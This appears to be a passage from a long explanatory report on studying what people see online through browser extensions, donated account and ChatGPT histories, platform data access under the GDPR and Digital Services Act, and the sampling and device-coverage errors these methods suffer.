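A check every minute is too coarse to time a single visit. A 20-second visit has a one-in-three chance of coinciding with a check. If each positive check counts as a minute, the extension will record either 60 seconds or none. Recorded time still averages 20 seconds over many such visits, so the method can work for comparing large groups over months. Stray and colleagues reported differences in active time of 0.2 to 0.37 minutes per day, far too small to detect in one person's data.

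Sites that change their content without loading a new page cause a further problem. Kohlbrenner and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which changes the address and redraws the page itself when a viewer clicks on another video. A recorder that counts only page loads would count ten videos as one visit, so WebScience monitors both page loads and these changes within a page.

### When a site changes

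The selector for a post on X works only as long as X keeps the label "tweet" in its markup. If X renames the label, Maria's browser will still display the post, but the extension's search will return an empty list without an error, just as it would on a page without posts. Najafi and colleagues warn that the resulting gaps are difficult to detect afterwards.

A complete failure is the easiest to notice, because the number of recorded posts drops to zero for everyone. Partial failures are more dangerous because they can look like a change in users' behaviour or in the algorithm. Suppose 1,000 volunteers see 100 posts each per day, and 10% of the posts contain links. The platform gives a fifth of its users a new layout, in which the extension can no longer find posts with links. The daily total falls only from 100,000 to 98,000, which would attract little attention, but the recorded share of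 posts with links drops from 10% to 8.2%. A researcher could easily conclude that the platform had started to demote them. If the platform then introduced the layout gradually for everyone, the recorded share would decline smoothly over several weeks.

Recording failures can also distort measures that use the missing data as a denominator. An engagement rate, for example, is the number of actions such as likes and shares divided by the number of posts seen. If an extension misses half of the views, a true rate of 5% appears as 10%. Stray and colleagues had planned to report this rate, but a software fault made their record of Facebook views unreliable before September 2024. The fault affected the baseline period, before the experiment began changing the feed. They reported the total number of actions instead.

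Network capture has similar faults. For example, a recorder that monitors the wrong address would miss data. Stray and colleagues had an address problem in the part of their system that changed the feed. One of the algorithms they tested was supposed to alter feeds on X from 5 October 2024, but until 21 October it worked only at x.com, not at twitter.com.

Teams can detect many of these failures by comparing measures that should rise and fall together. If visits to a site stay constant and posts per visit fall overnight, the extension is a more likely cause than a change in users' behavior. Breaking the figures down by browser, site version and volunteer helps, because a fault that affects a fifth of people may hardly change the average. GESIS Surf has dashboards that show how much data is arriving, and it stores the settings in use with every record. Haim and Nienierza saved the version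 numbers of the extension and its list of selectors with each visit, so researchers could check whether a jump in the data coincided with an update.

Automatic checks on the server catch only some faults. Rally, a platform for browser studies that Mozilla ran with Kohlbrenner and colleagues, compared each upload with the format the researchers expected. Such a check can reject a record that lacks a required field, but it can't detect a post that the extension never recorded.

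Once a team has found the fault, it needs to get new selectors to volunteers quickly. If the selectors are part of the extension, the team must publish an update through the browser's official store, which can take time. Haim and Nienierza's extension instead regularly fetched its selectors from a central server. New selectors only fix later recordings. The team can recover the posts already missed itself only if the extension saved complete pages or responses, from which a corrected program can extract them.

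### Automatic repair

*Social-Annotate*, which adds survey forms to the pages of 12 social media and messaging platforms, uses a language model to write new selectors. The user supplies a saved copy of the page. The repair software searches it for elements that look like posts, and flags the page if its structure has changed substantially. It then shortens the HTML and sends it to a model such as Claude or Gemini, with a description of the fields the software needs. The model proposes selectors, and the software tests them on the saved page. If they fail, the software sends the error to the model for another attempt.

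The software next opens the page in a real browser with the extension running. It scrolls, checks that a survey form appears with the posts, fills in a test answer and checks that the saved record has the right identifier, time and engagement counts. It then lists the changes to the selectors, and a person has to approve these before the extension uses the new selectors.

Najafi and colleagues tested this on five archived pages from X, then called Twitter for the first four, dating from 2010, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2026. The forms worked on all five. The software captured every field except the posting time on the 2010 page, which had no standard format for it. Two archived Bluesky pages, from 2023 and 2026, also passed. No archived pages were available for Reddit, Mastodon, WhatsApp, Telegram and Truth Social, so the model received a current page from each without existing selectors, and it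 again produced selectors that worked. LinkedIn's page was too long for the model. The researchers did not test Instagram, where some elements, such as comments, appear only after a click.

The tests are good evidence that a language model can write working selectors for varied page designs, but weaker evidence about a study in progress. Each test began with an already saved page, so the results don't show how long a fault would go unnoticed. Najafi and colleagues also don't report what proportion of the posts on each page the new selectors found, and a selector that misses every tenth post would distort a time series. The human check matters because a new selector that works can also distort the series by defining a post slightly differently from the old one.

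### Limits set by the browser

Browsers don't run extensions in private windows unless the user separately allows it. Volunteers can therefore hide any visit by opening a private window, and the data will contain no sign of it. GESIS Surf has its own private mode, which suspends recording for 15 minutes. The data then omit the page's address and contents but include a label showing that the participant used the mode, so researchers can count the interruptions.

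Chrome's current rules for extensions, called Manifest V3, affect long recordings because the browser now shuts down a background script when it is idle. Kohlbrenner and colleagues described these scripts as running persistently. Anything the script held only in its memory is lost when it shuts down, which would include a timer for Maria's visit if it were kept there. GESIS Surf sends its background script a regular signal, or heartbeat, to keep it running while the person browses, and saves its records in the browser's database.

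Manifest V3 also forbids extensions from downloading new code after installation. They may still download data, including lists of selectors, so a team can still make repairs from a central server, as Haim and Nienierza did. If a site changes so much that the extension needs new code, the team has to release an update through the store.

### The research toolkits

Building all this for a single study is expensive, and few teams have done it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues searched for research that had recorded people's use of their own devices outside a laboratory, with at least ten participants and at least 30 days of data from one of them. In a sample of the literature, they found 284 papers containing 290 studies, and they weighted the results to represent all the papers their search had returned. Researchers had built their own recording software in only 17.5% of the studies. This gave them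 the most control over measurement, but these studies had a median of 157 participants, compared with 2,651 in studies that used a commercial data provider and 4,462 in those that worked with a partner such as a platform.

The review also found that most measurement was crude. Among the studies that measured attention, 77.6% simply counted visits to different sites. Excluding studies of online courses and shops, only 8.3% tested a change to what people saw, and nearly all of these used software the researchers had built themselves. The review covers work up to about 2022, before most of the current tools existed.

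Its authors built WebScience and Rally in response. WebScience is open-source code that researchers can put into their own extensions to record page visits, attention and links shared on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Through Rally, Mozilla recruited Firefox users, reviewed each study's code and stored the data on its own servers, and researchers could not copy the data off them. At the time of the paper, about 6,500 people had signed up.

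Later toolkits cover other parts of the work. *Webmunk* (Farronato, Fradkin and Karr, 2024) presents an extension that records web addresses, page elements, clicks and scroll positions. It can also change pages differently for different participants, so researchers can run experiments while people shop or read the news. The project's website also lists cookies and browser settings among the data the extension can record. GESIS Surf is designed for long-running panels, in which the same people answer surveys and share their browsing. GESIS's earlier open-source tool, WebTrack, also captured the content of pages. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, lists an article that demonstrates WebTrack with data from 1,185 participants.

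Northeastern University's browser extension, webusage, collected the data for Robertson and colleagues' study of Google Search, and for studies of extremist YouTube channels and of how the parts of a Google results page affect clicks. According to gitronald's documentation, *Web Usage Study*, the extension logs the address and time of every page a person visits, and saves the HTML of pages on selected sites, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. It can also collect records from a person's accounts, such as their Google history and advertising preferences.

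For the fourth kind, the extension opens pages that the participant did not request, such as the YouTube homepage or the results of a fixed Google search. Because every participant's computer can run the same search, researchers can compare the results knowing that differences are not due to what people typed. The extension can also load a page in a normal and a private window, and differences between the two copies help show how much the site personalised it.

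## What people donate, and whose permission it needs

A browser extension starts recording on the day a volunteer installs it. Researchers can also ask her for the data a platform already holds on her, or buy records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. These sources contain different data, and most include information about people who never agreed to take part.

### Extensions, archives and panels

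A browser extension copies pages as they appear, so it can record what a person ignored. Tracking Exposed, a group that studied recommendation algorithms, built one for YouTube. Whenever a volunteer opened a video, the extension recorded the suggested videos beside it, with each one's position and channel, and whether YouTube had marked it as recommended for that viewer.

The watch history in a YouTube account archive lists only the videos the person played. Suppose YouTube suggests 1,000 videos to Maria in a month and she plays 50 of them, 25 of which are about politics. Her archive shows that half of the videos she played were political, but not how many of the suggestions were. If 100 of the 1,000 suggestions were political, she played 25% of the political ones and under 3% of the rest, so she was seeking politics out. If 600 were political, she played about 4% of the political ones and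 6% of the rest, so she was, if anything, avoiding politics.

TikTok's archive comes closer to a record of exposure, because the app plays videos automatically and lists even those that people skip immediately. Researchers can estimate viewing time from the gap between the start of one video and the next, though the gap also includes any time when the person wasn't watching.

Archives have large advantages over extensions because they can go back years and cover every device on which the person used the account. In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, so a platform can't simply refuse.

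The Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, used TikTok archives to study the campaign before Berlin's state election on 20 September 2026. Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was sehen Berliner:innen vor der Wahl auf TikTok?* (2026) describes the project, which also covered Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Donors received an analysis of their own feed in return. More than 900 people had taken part in an earlier round for the 2025 federal election.

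The institute's first results for Berlin came from public view counts. Between 1 July and early September, videos from the Greens' accounts had more than 6 million views, those from the Social Democrats about 4 million, and those from the far-right AfD about 640,000. These totals don't show who the viewers were, or whether they could vote in Berlin. The donated histories can link the videos to people the researchers know something about. The institute also invited people at a festival on 13 September to donate on the spot, but files donated that day can't cover the last week of the campaign.

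Commercial panels are the third source. Companies such as Comscore and YouGov pay members to install tracking software and supply the records to researchers, usually as a list of web addresses with the time and length of each visit. These companies often have thousands of members and already know their ages and other details. For news sites, a researcher can try to fetch the article at each address later, with the losses that Ulloa and colleagues measured. A feed can't be fetched this way. Facebook's home page, for example, has the same address for everyone, so the record shows that a person spent 20 minutes there but not which posts they saw.

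| | Extension | Account archive | Commercial panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items offered and ignored | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Text of the page | Yes, if the study saves it | Varies by platform | Usually not |
| Period | From installation | Often years back | From joining the panel |
| Devices | One browser | All those using the account | Those with the company's software |
| Who chooses what to record | Researchers | Platform | Panel company |

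### Donated chatbot histories

Outsiders studying real chatbot conversations used to rely mainly on chats that people had agreed to make public. ShareGPT, a Chrome extension, gathered individual conversations that its users chose to share. WildChat offered a chatbot to people who knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. Nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation.

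Two research teams have since collected complete ChatGPT histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. They requested their data from OpenAI and uploaded the file to the researchers' website for $5. They could earn smaller payments for a survey and for optional extras such as images. The corpus contains 825,672 turns (one prompt and its reply) from December 2022 to January 2026.

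The team presents this as an exercise of the GDPR's right of access, but only about half of the donors lived in the EU, in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The other 149 lived in the United States, where OpenAI also offers its export tool.

The second team, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), recruited people for *How People Use ChatGPT* through Clickworker, a site for small paid online tasks. They collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people: 557 in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. They paid at least the local minimum wage for the time the task was expected to take.

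A complete history shows how one person's use changes, which single shared conversations can't. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first and last three active months of 449 people, typically 20 months apart. They used a language model to identify expressive conversations, in which the person mainly shared emotions, statements or reflections. The share of these conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for 81% of the people. In a collection of separate chats, a similar rise could have come entirely from new users with different habits.

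The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with the model on only 35% of the conversations it had labelled expressive. Many of the others were requests for help that included some personal detail. The comparison over time therefore depends on the model making this mistake about equally often in both periods.

Full histories also contain longer exchanges. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 WildChat users who met the same activity thresholds. The donors averaged 6 turns per conversation and were active over 714 days, compared with 2.6 turns and 333 days for the WildChat users. Part of the difference may be because people used WildChat for occasional questions and did the rest of their chatting elsewhere.

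Donors wrote most of these messages before they heard of the study, so knowing researchers would read them can't have influenced what they wrote. They could still have deleted embarrassing conversations before exporting the file.

Unlike a watch history, a chat history shows offers that the person turned down, because it contains the chatbot's replies as well as the person's prompts. Karnam and colleagues looked for turns in which ChatGPT ended a reply with a question or a suggested next step. In conversations of more than one turn, participants followed such a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, and were offered one but didn't follow it in another 24.6%. The share of conversations in which they followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. GPT-4o also produced the labels, which matched human judgement on this task 75% of the time.

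### The people who did not consent

A donor can consent only for herself. If she shares her Facebook feed, she also shares her friends' posts and the comments of people she has never met. If she has asked ChatGPT how to talk to her brother about his drinking, her chat history includes information about his health. He doesn't know that a university has it, and he can't withdraw it. Karnam and colleagues found that information about family and friends was the second most frequent kind of personal data in users' messages, just behind locations.

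European law doesn't always require the brother's consent. Researchers can rely on other grounds in the GDPR, such as carrying out a task in the public interest, and Article 14 excuses them from informing people when that would take disproportionate effort. Health data need a further justification. In practice, his privacy depends mostly on what the researchers delete and who can read the rest.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a script in each participant's browser to remove names, email addresses, other direct identifiers and the account profile from the export before uploading it. They acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes descriptions of workplaces, life events or other people. A donor's brother, for example, may still be identifiable without his name if he is the only physics teacher in a village the donor has mentioned.

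Karnam and colleagues left out the file with the donor's profile, but concede that the conversations may still reveal who someone is. They keep the data on secure servers and will delete it within three years of finishing the research.

Researchers can pass the text to another party when they analyze it. Karnam and colleagues labelled the conversations with an OpenAI model, reasoning that OpenAI had already received them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used a Google model to group conversations by topic, so Google received text that the donors had given only to OpenAI. The service's terms bar Google from training on the text.

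Publication is the hardest step to reverse. WildChat's conversations are public, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not publish their donors' conversations, because several years of chats can identify a person even without names, and because the donors had agreed to research, not publication. They released the labels for each conversation, with the donor's age, gender and country, so other researchers can recalculate every percentage. To check whether a label was right, academics must apply for access to the text, and they can read only part of it.

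Each of these protections limits what a study can measure. Haim and Nienierza, for example, kept only public Facebook posts, so their data lack the private posts of participants' friends, and friends' posts account for about a fifth of views in the American feed. Unless programmed to keep politicians' names, a script that removes personal names could delete them too, making political conversations harder to find.

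### What a language model can infer after filtering

Filtering also leaves a lot of information about the donor. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much, using ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in the same four countries. They removed every message in which Llama 3.3 70B found a direct statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked the same model to guess the writer's age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

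They scored the guesses with F1, which combines how often the model is right when it names a group with what share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model reached 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For at least half of the people whose country or gender the model got right, it had settled on the correct answer within the first 5% of their history.

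The country score may be partly due to incomplete filtering. The paper's introduction describes removing named entities, such as people and places, but in its methods section the name detector only counts disclosures. The filter removed messages that stated something about the writer's identity, so it could have missed a question about buses in Lagos. If such questions stayed in, the result shows how little this kind of filter protects people, and is weaker evidence that style and topic alone reveal personal information.

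The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the writer was male. It did not identify the correct age group for any of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It identified about half of the Pakistanis, and often took fluent English as a sign that the writer was American.

Knowing that a writer is probably a Nigerian woman does not reveal her name, and Zaman and Garimella did not try to identify anyone or to infer anything about the relatives and colleagues whom donors mentioned. But in a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, EU data protection authorities treated the ability to infer facts about a person as a separate risk, alongside singling her out and linking her records. By that standard, removing names from a chat history is not enough to make it anonymous.

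Lists of videos and searches raise the same problem, although they contain far fewer of the person's own words. For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories. Chat histories best predicted age, education and voting preference, Google searches best predicted gender and income, and YouTube searches best predicted religion. The watch history was the weakest source for five of the six attributes, but it gave an F1 of 0.86 for gender. Always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74, since 174 of the 212 were men.

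Tracking Exposed likewise treated the sequence of videos a volunteer watched as personal data. It gave each volunteer a pseudonym made of three random foods and never disclosed a sequence to anyone else. It deleted records after six months unless the volunteer chose another period of up to a year. The time limit is sensible protection, but it prevents researchers from following one person's recommendations for more than a year.

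### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Researchers may have their volunteers' consent but not the platform's. The best-known conflict over this involved New York University's Ad Observatory, part of the Cybersecurity for Democracy project. In 2020 its researchers released Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads volunteers saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing them. Facebook's public Ad Library listed political ads but included little information about whom advertisers had targeted.

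In October 2020 Facebook told the researchers to stop. On 3 August 2021 it suspended the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project, along with their access to its data tools. Mike Clark, a director of product management, defended the decision in a post titled *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*. He argued that the project broke the company's rules on automated collection and had gathered usernames and profile links from people who had neither installed the extension nor agreed to take part. He also cited the privacy programme that Facebook had to run under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. Facebook offered researchers its own data on ad targeting as an alternative.

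The researchers replied that the names belonged to advertisers, who had paid to show their messages to strangers. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it to users, and reported that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about volunteers' friends. Two days after the suspension, Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

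The researchers had the better argument in this case, because an advertiser has a much weaker claim to privacy than a friend whose post happens to be on the page. But Facebook's general concern was reasonable. An extension with permission to read Facebook can read everything the volunteer sees there, and the company can't tell from outside which parts it keeps. Facebook had also been through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which people who installed a quiz app gave away their friends' data as well as their own. Open code and independent review, which Ad Observer had, largely address that concern, but a rule against all automated collection still prohibits extensions that have both.

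The suspension left the extension in volunteers' browsers but cut off the researchers' access to the Ad Library's data, which they needed to compare with the ads volunteers had seen. Other projects still collect both kinds of data. Who Targets Me's *Why do we keep running our browser extension?* explains that ad libraries show most of the ads that ran but not the series of ads that one person saw. The platforms also fail to label some political ads, and researchers can find these omissions only with a record from another source.

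### Access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data that they once had to request as a favour. Both are limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

Article 40(12) gives eligible researchers at universities and non-profit organisations access to data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first penalty under the Act, fining X €120 million, partly because X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves. The Commission has since accepted a plan that X must carry out by January 2027. Public data show what people posted and sometimes how many views it had, but not who saw it.

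Article 40(4) also covers data that are not public. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. For many of the largest American companies, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian regulator CRC's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*.

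The regulation's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, give examples of what researchers may request. These include individual users' "content exposure and engagement histories", data that the platform uses to personalise recommendations, and results of its own A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of a feature to different users. Volunteers cannot supply the last two. With them, a researcher could compare a feed with the data used to personalise it, or see what happened when the platform changed the ranking for a random group.

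Nobody asks the users in those records for consent. The applicant must name another legal basis, either a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, and show that the data will be secure. The regulator may require the researchers to work inside a secure system that the data never leave. They would then need special arrangements to connect the platform's records with survey answers or donated data they have collected. However, the regulation anticipates that researchers will combine sources, and it forbids platforms to restrict the researchers' software.

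Researchers also have to justify requests for data they could get elsewhere, for example by showing that the other source is unreliable. A team with a large set of donated feeds may therefore need to document the gaps in those feeds before it can get the platform's data. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing a request, but they may lead to stricter security.

Platforms still have room to resist. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that companies exploit this by interpreting the word to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets they have prepared in advance. Aggregates can show that 10% of a country's views went to political videos, but not whether the viewers had asked for them. The recital on individual histories supports a broader reading, but recitals guide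 the interpretation of EU law and are not themselves binding.

ChatGPT must comply with the same rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). As Bruns notes, the Commission classed it as a search engine because it can search the web and the Act has no category for AI services. That could lead to arguments over whether the rules cover conversations that involve no search, which contain much of the sensitive material in donated histories.

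### Extension stores and American law

Article 40 covers data that platforms provide. It does not mention browser extensions, which also need approval from browser makers. Google allows extensions in the Chrome Web Store to collect browsing activity only as far as a user-visible feature requires, and tells developers to request the narrowest permissions that will work. Since November 2025, Mozilla has required new Firefox extensions to declare what personal data they collect.

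These rules affect how a study is designed. Tracking Exposed asked for access only to YouTube and its own server, so its extension could not see which site had led a volunteer to a video. Who Targets Me shows its users which political advertisers are targeting them. This gives the extension an obvious purpose for them, but seeing the results might change how they react to later ads.

A store can also remove an extension. Tracking Exposed reports that this happened to its extensions a few times but doesn't give the reasons. A team whose extension has been removed can't recruit through the store or use it to send volunteers an update when a site changes.

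In the United States, researchers have had to rely mainly on court decisions. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in December 2021, would have given vetted researchers access to platform data, but the versions introduced up to 2023 lapsed.

The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has become less of a threat. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed authorised access under the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to see. That helps studies in which volunteers open their own accounts, though the case was about a police officer and a licence-plate database. Breach of contract is a separate risk. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, an appeals court found in 2022 that copying public profiles probably did not violate the hacking law, but a lower court held later that year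 that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

X used the contract argument against researchers in 2023, when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive for a small organisation.

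In 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, asked a federal court to rule that Meta could not hold him liable for a browser extension he wanted to release. The extension would let Facebook users unfollow everyone at once, emptying their feeds, and let those who agreed share data for a study of the effects. The judge dismissed the case that November as premature because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool. To get a ruling, he would first have to build it and perhaps wait for Meta to object.

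## Whose screens are missing from the data

Suppose a research team invites Maria and three of her colleagues to install its browser extension. Anna refuses. Ben installs it and removes it after four days. Tom keeps it on his laptop but reads most of his feed on his phone, where the extension can't run. Maria keeps it and reads everything on her laptop, but she stops visiting a gossip site because she knows the researchers would see it. The data will misrepresent all four people, and a method that captures Tom's phone use would still miss Anna.

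Survey researchers sort such problems with a scheme called total survey error, which traces possible mistakes in an estimate to the steps that produced it. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted the scheme to the traces people leave on online platforms. It separates measurement errors, where the recorded value for a person differs from the true one, from representation errors, where the people in the data differ from the population of interest. Representation errors include coverage error (the recruiting list leaves some people out), sampling error (researchers contact only part of the list), nonresponse error (people decline) and adjustment error (the correction for the other errors is itself wrong).

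*When survey science met web tracking* (Bosch Jover and Revilla, 2022) sets out an error framework for tracking software that participants install themselves. Bosch Jover, who also publishes as Bosch, lists untracked devices under both measurement error and missing data in his training slides, *Measuring Citizen's Digital Behaviours Using Web Trackers and Data Donations*. Tom's record has both problems because his phone was not tracked. His total is too low, and everything he did on the phone is missing. Maria's record is accurate, but she would have spent the week differently without the study.

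### Refusing and leaving

Two recent experiments have published counts for each stage of recruitment. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports the effects on their opinions. The polling company YouGov recruited the participants. Stray and colleagues used more than a dozen market research firms to recruit participants for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which reordered feeds through an extension.

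| Stage | Gauthier and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Approached | 13,265 | 255,449 |
| Passed the screening | 9,831 | 90,700 |
| Agreed | 8,363 gave consent | 17,095 installed the extension |
| Started | 6,043 finished the first survey | 9,386 finished the first survey and kept the extension for a week |
| Answered the last survey | 4,965 | 3,739 |
| Had their feeds recorded | 784 before the experiment, 599 after | 9,386 |

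At the end of each survey in the X study, participants could choose to run the extension in Chrome on a desktop computer for $2 or $2.50. It saved the first 100 posts under each feed setting to a file, which they then uploaded. About 13% of those who finished the first survey did this (784 people), and 12% of those who finished the last (599 people). The researchers repeated the offer with each survey, so some of the 599 may not be among the 784, and the difference between the two figures is not the number of people who dropped out.

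The results on political opinions therefore come from 4,965 people, but the results on how the experiment changed people's feeds come from 599. Gauthier and colleagues advise caution about the feed results because the group is small, and it may also be unusual. The extension showed that 89% of the people who ran it were using their assigned feed, while 85% of the full sample said they had mostly kept to theirs. The gap is weak evidence because the measures differ, but it would fit with people who were willing to run an extension also being more diligent participants.

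The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lost the most potential participants at screening. To pass, people had to be using Chrome on a laptop or desktop at that moment, use Facebook, X or Reddit, and do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. The last question asked whether they were interested in taking part. The 164,749 people who failed include both ineligible people and people who didn't want to take part, and the published counts don't separate the two groups.

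Only about 16% of the people who passed the screening installed the extension. (The published figure of 19% also counts installations by people from sources with no screening data.) More than 40% of the installers removed it within a week. Stray and colleagues suspect that many were confused about payment, since they would receive $5 for each of two surveys that were months away.

Losses varied greatly between recruiters. Among eligible people recruited through CloudResearch, a platform for academic studies, 66% installed the extension, and 74% of those kept it for a week. For a firm called Audience Align, the figures were 11% and 44%. So refusal depends partly on who is asking and what people expect from a study, as well as on their attitude to privacy. Recruitment cost more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the final sample.

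The last survey received 3,739 responses, at most 40% of that sample, though 53% answered at least one of the two later surveys. Of the final sample, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. In the X study, 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

### What balance checks can rule out

Experimenters usually publish a balance check, which compares the groups on traits measured at the start. Stray and colleagues compared the control group with everyone else on ten traits, including age, education, party and earlier time on each site, and found no difference larger than chance could explain. They also checked whether the altered feeds affected who stayed in the study, and found that people with an altered feed were 0.3 percentage points more likely to answer a later survey. Given the margin of error, the true difference is unlikely to exceed three points in either direction.

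This is good evidence that the random assignment worked and that the new feeds didn't drive many people away. The new rankings can't have caused the heavy losses in the first week, because the researchers left every feed unchanged for at least two weeks after a person joined. Those losses make the sample less typical of Americans without making the groups less comparable.

Even when the same number of people leave each group, the groups may lose different kinds of people. Suppose 100 people leave the first group because the new posts annoy them, and 100 leave the second because they are bored. The people who remain in the first group are those who liked the new posts, so the posts will seem to have pleased people more than they did. If the people who left the two groups have similar ages and party loyalties, no balance check will reveal the problem.

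A balance check also compares the groups only with each other. A sample made up entirely of graduates who use Chrome could pass it, but the results might still not apply to anyone else.

When groups lose people at different rates, researchers can calculate how much the difference could have biased the results. In the X study, 22.7% of the people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who could keep theirs. Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus people from the group that kept more of its members. They did this twice, first with the least favourable assumption about who the surplus people were and then with the most favourable.

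This example uses the study's dropout rates and invented survey answers. Of 1,000 people in each group, 773 switchers and 791 others remain. Among the switchers, 232 (30.0%) agree with some statement, as do 200 (25.3%) of the others, so the apparent effect is 4.7 points. The second group has 18 surplus people. If all 18 agreed, removing them leaves 182 of 773 (23.5%), and the effect is 6.5 points. If none agreed, removing them leaves 200 of 773 (25.9%), and the effect is 4.1 points. The true effect then lies between 4.1 and 6.5 points, apart from ordinary sampling error.

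The range is narrow because the dropout rates are close. Gauthier and colleagues conclude from their own bounds that attrition doesn't explain their results. But the method assumes that having to switch made some people drop out and made nobody stay who would otherwise have left. The bounds apply only to people who would have stayed in either group, not to the thousands who never joined.

### The phone gap

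Tom's case is more common than Ben's and much harder to see in the data. In one week he sees 400 posts on his laptop, 40 of them about politics, and 1,200 on his phone, 30 of them about politics. The extension records only the laptop posts, so it measures a political share of 10%, when the true share across both devices is 70 out of 1,600, or 4.4%.

The error equals the fraction of his posts that he sees on the phone multiplied by the difference between the two political shares:

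0.75 × (10% − 2.5%) = 5.6 percentage points

Suppose a browser extension records what a man sees on his laptop but not on his phone. He sees 400 posts on the laptop, 40 of them political, and 1,200 on the phone, 30 of them political. The extension finds 40 of his 70 political posts, and the measured political share is 10% when the true share is about 4.4%. The count can only be too low, but the share can be too high or too low. The error in the share would vanish if he saw the same mix on both devices, and it would change sign if the phone showed him a higher proportion of political posts than the laptop. A survey can ask him roughly how much he uses his phone, but that isn't enough to correct the figure. If the researchers knew only that he had seen 1,200 posts there, the true share could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of them was political, to 77.5%, if all were.

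Data from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggest that browser records may miss much of people's social media use. Before the experiment began, the median participant with Facebook data spent 2.6 minutes a day on the site in the recorded browser. The medians were 0.8 minutes for Reddit and 0.2 for X. Yet 52% of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The figures aren't directly comparable, because that question covered every site and device and many people overestimate their use. Still, phone use probably accounts for much of the difference, even though participants were chosen for using a computer.

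Researchers call this problem undercoverage. Bosch and Revilla (2021), in *When survey science met online tracking*, distinguish four forms of it: an untracked device, an untracked browser on a tracked device, activity inside apps, and an untracked network. At the time, browser plug-ins worked only on PCs and Macs, and tracking apps did not work on iPhones. A proxy, which sends a device's internet traffic through another server, worked on any device but recorded traffic only on networks where the participant had set it up.

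The slides in *Measuring Citizen's Digital Behaviours* illustrate this with one person who owns a Windows laptop, an Android phone and an Apple tablet and reads the news in five places for 3, 2, 3, 1 and 5 minutes, a total of 14 minutes. A tracker that covers only one of the five places would record between 1 and 5 minutes.

Published estimates of undercoverage are high. Bosch and Revilla cite a 2020 study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which only 28% of participants had the tracker on all their devices. Pew also found, in *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data* (2020), that people's tracking records were more likely not to match their survey answers if they had untracked devices.

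More recently, *Uncovering digital trace data biases* (Bosch Jover, Sturgis and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in commercial panels in Spain, Portugal and Italy, where more than 70% of participants used at least one device or browser that the panel did not track. The number and type of devices people owned mattered more than their personal characteristics. In simulations, this incomplete tracking often substantially biased estimates of how much online media people saw. The Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, where Bosch Jover works, cautions that the simulations may not capture every real-world complication. The share of participants who are only partly tracked is probably higher in academic projects that rely on one extension in one browser, because that setup undercovers almost every participant with a smartphone.

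Undercoverage also makes a zero hard to interpret. If the data contain no visits to a conspiracy site, a person whose devices were all tracked probably made none, but Tom may have made dozens on his phone. Bosch and Revilla suggest asking participants which devices they use and comparing their answers with the tracker's records, so that researchers at least know which zeros to trust.

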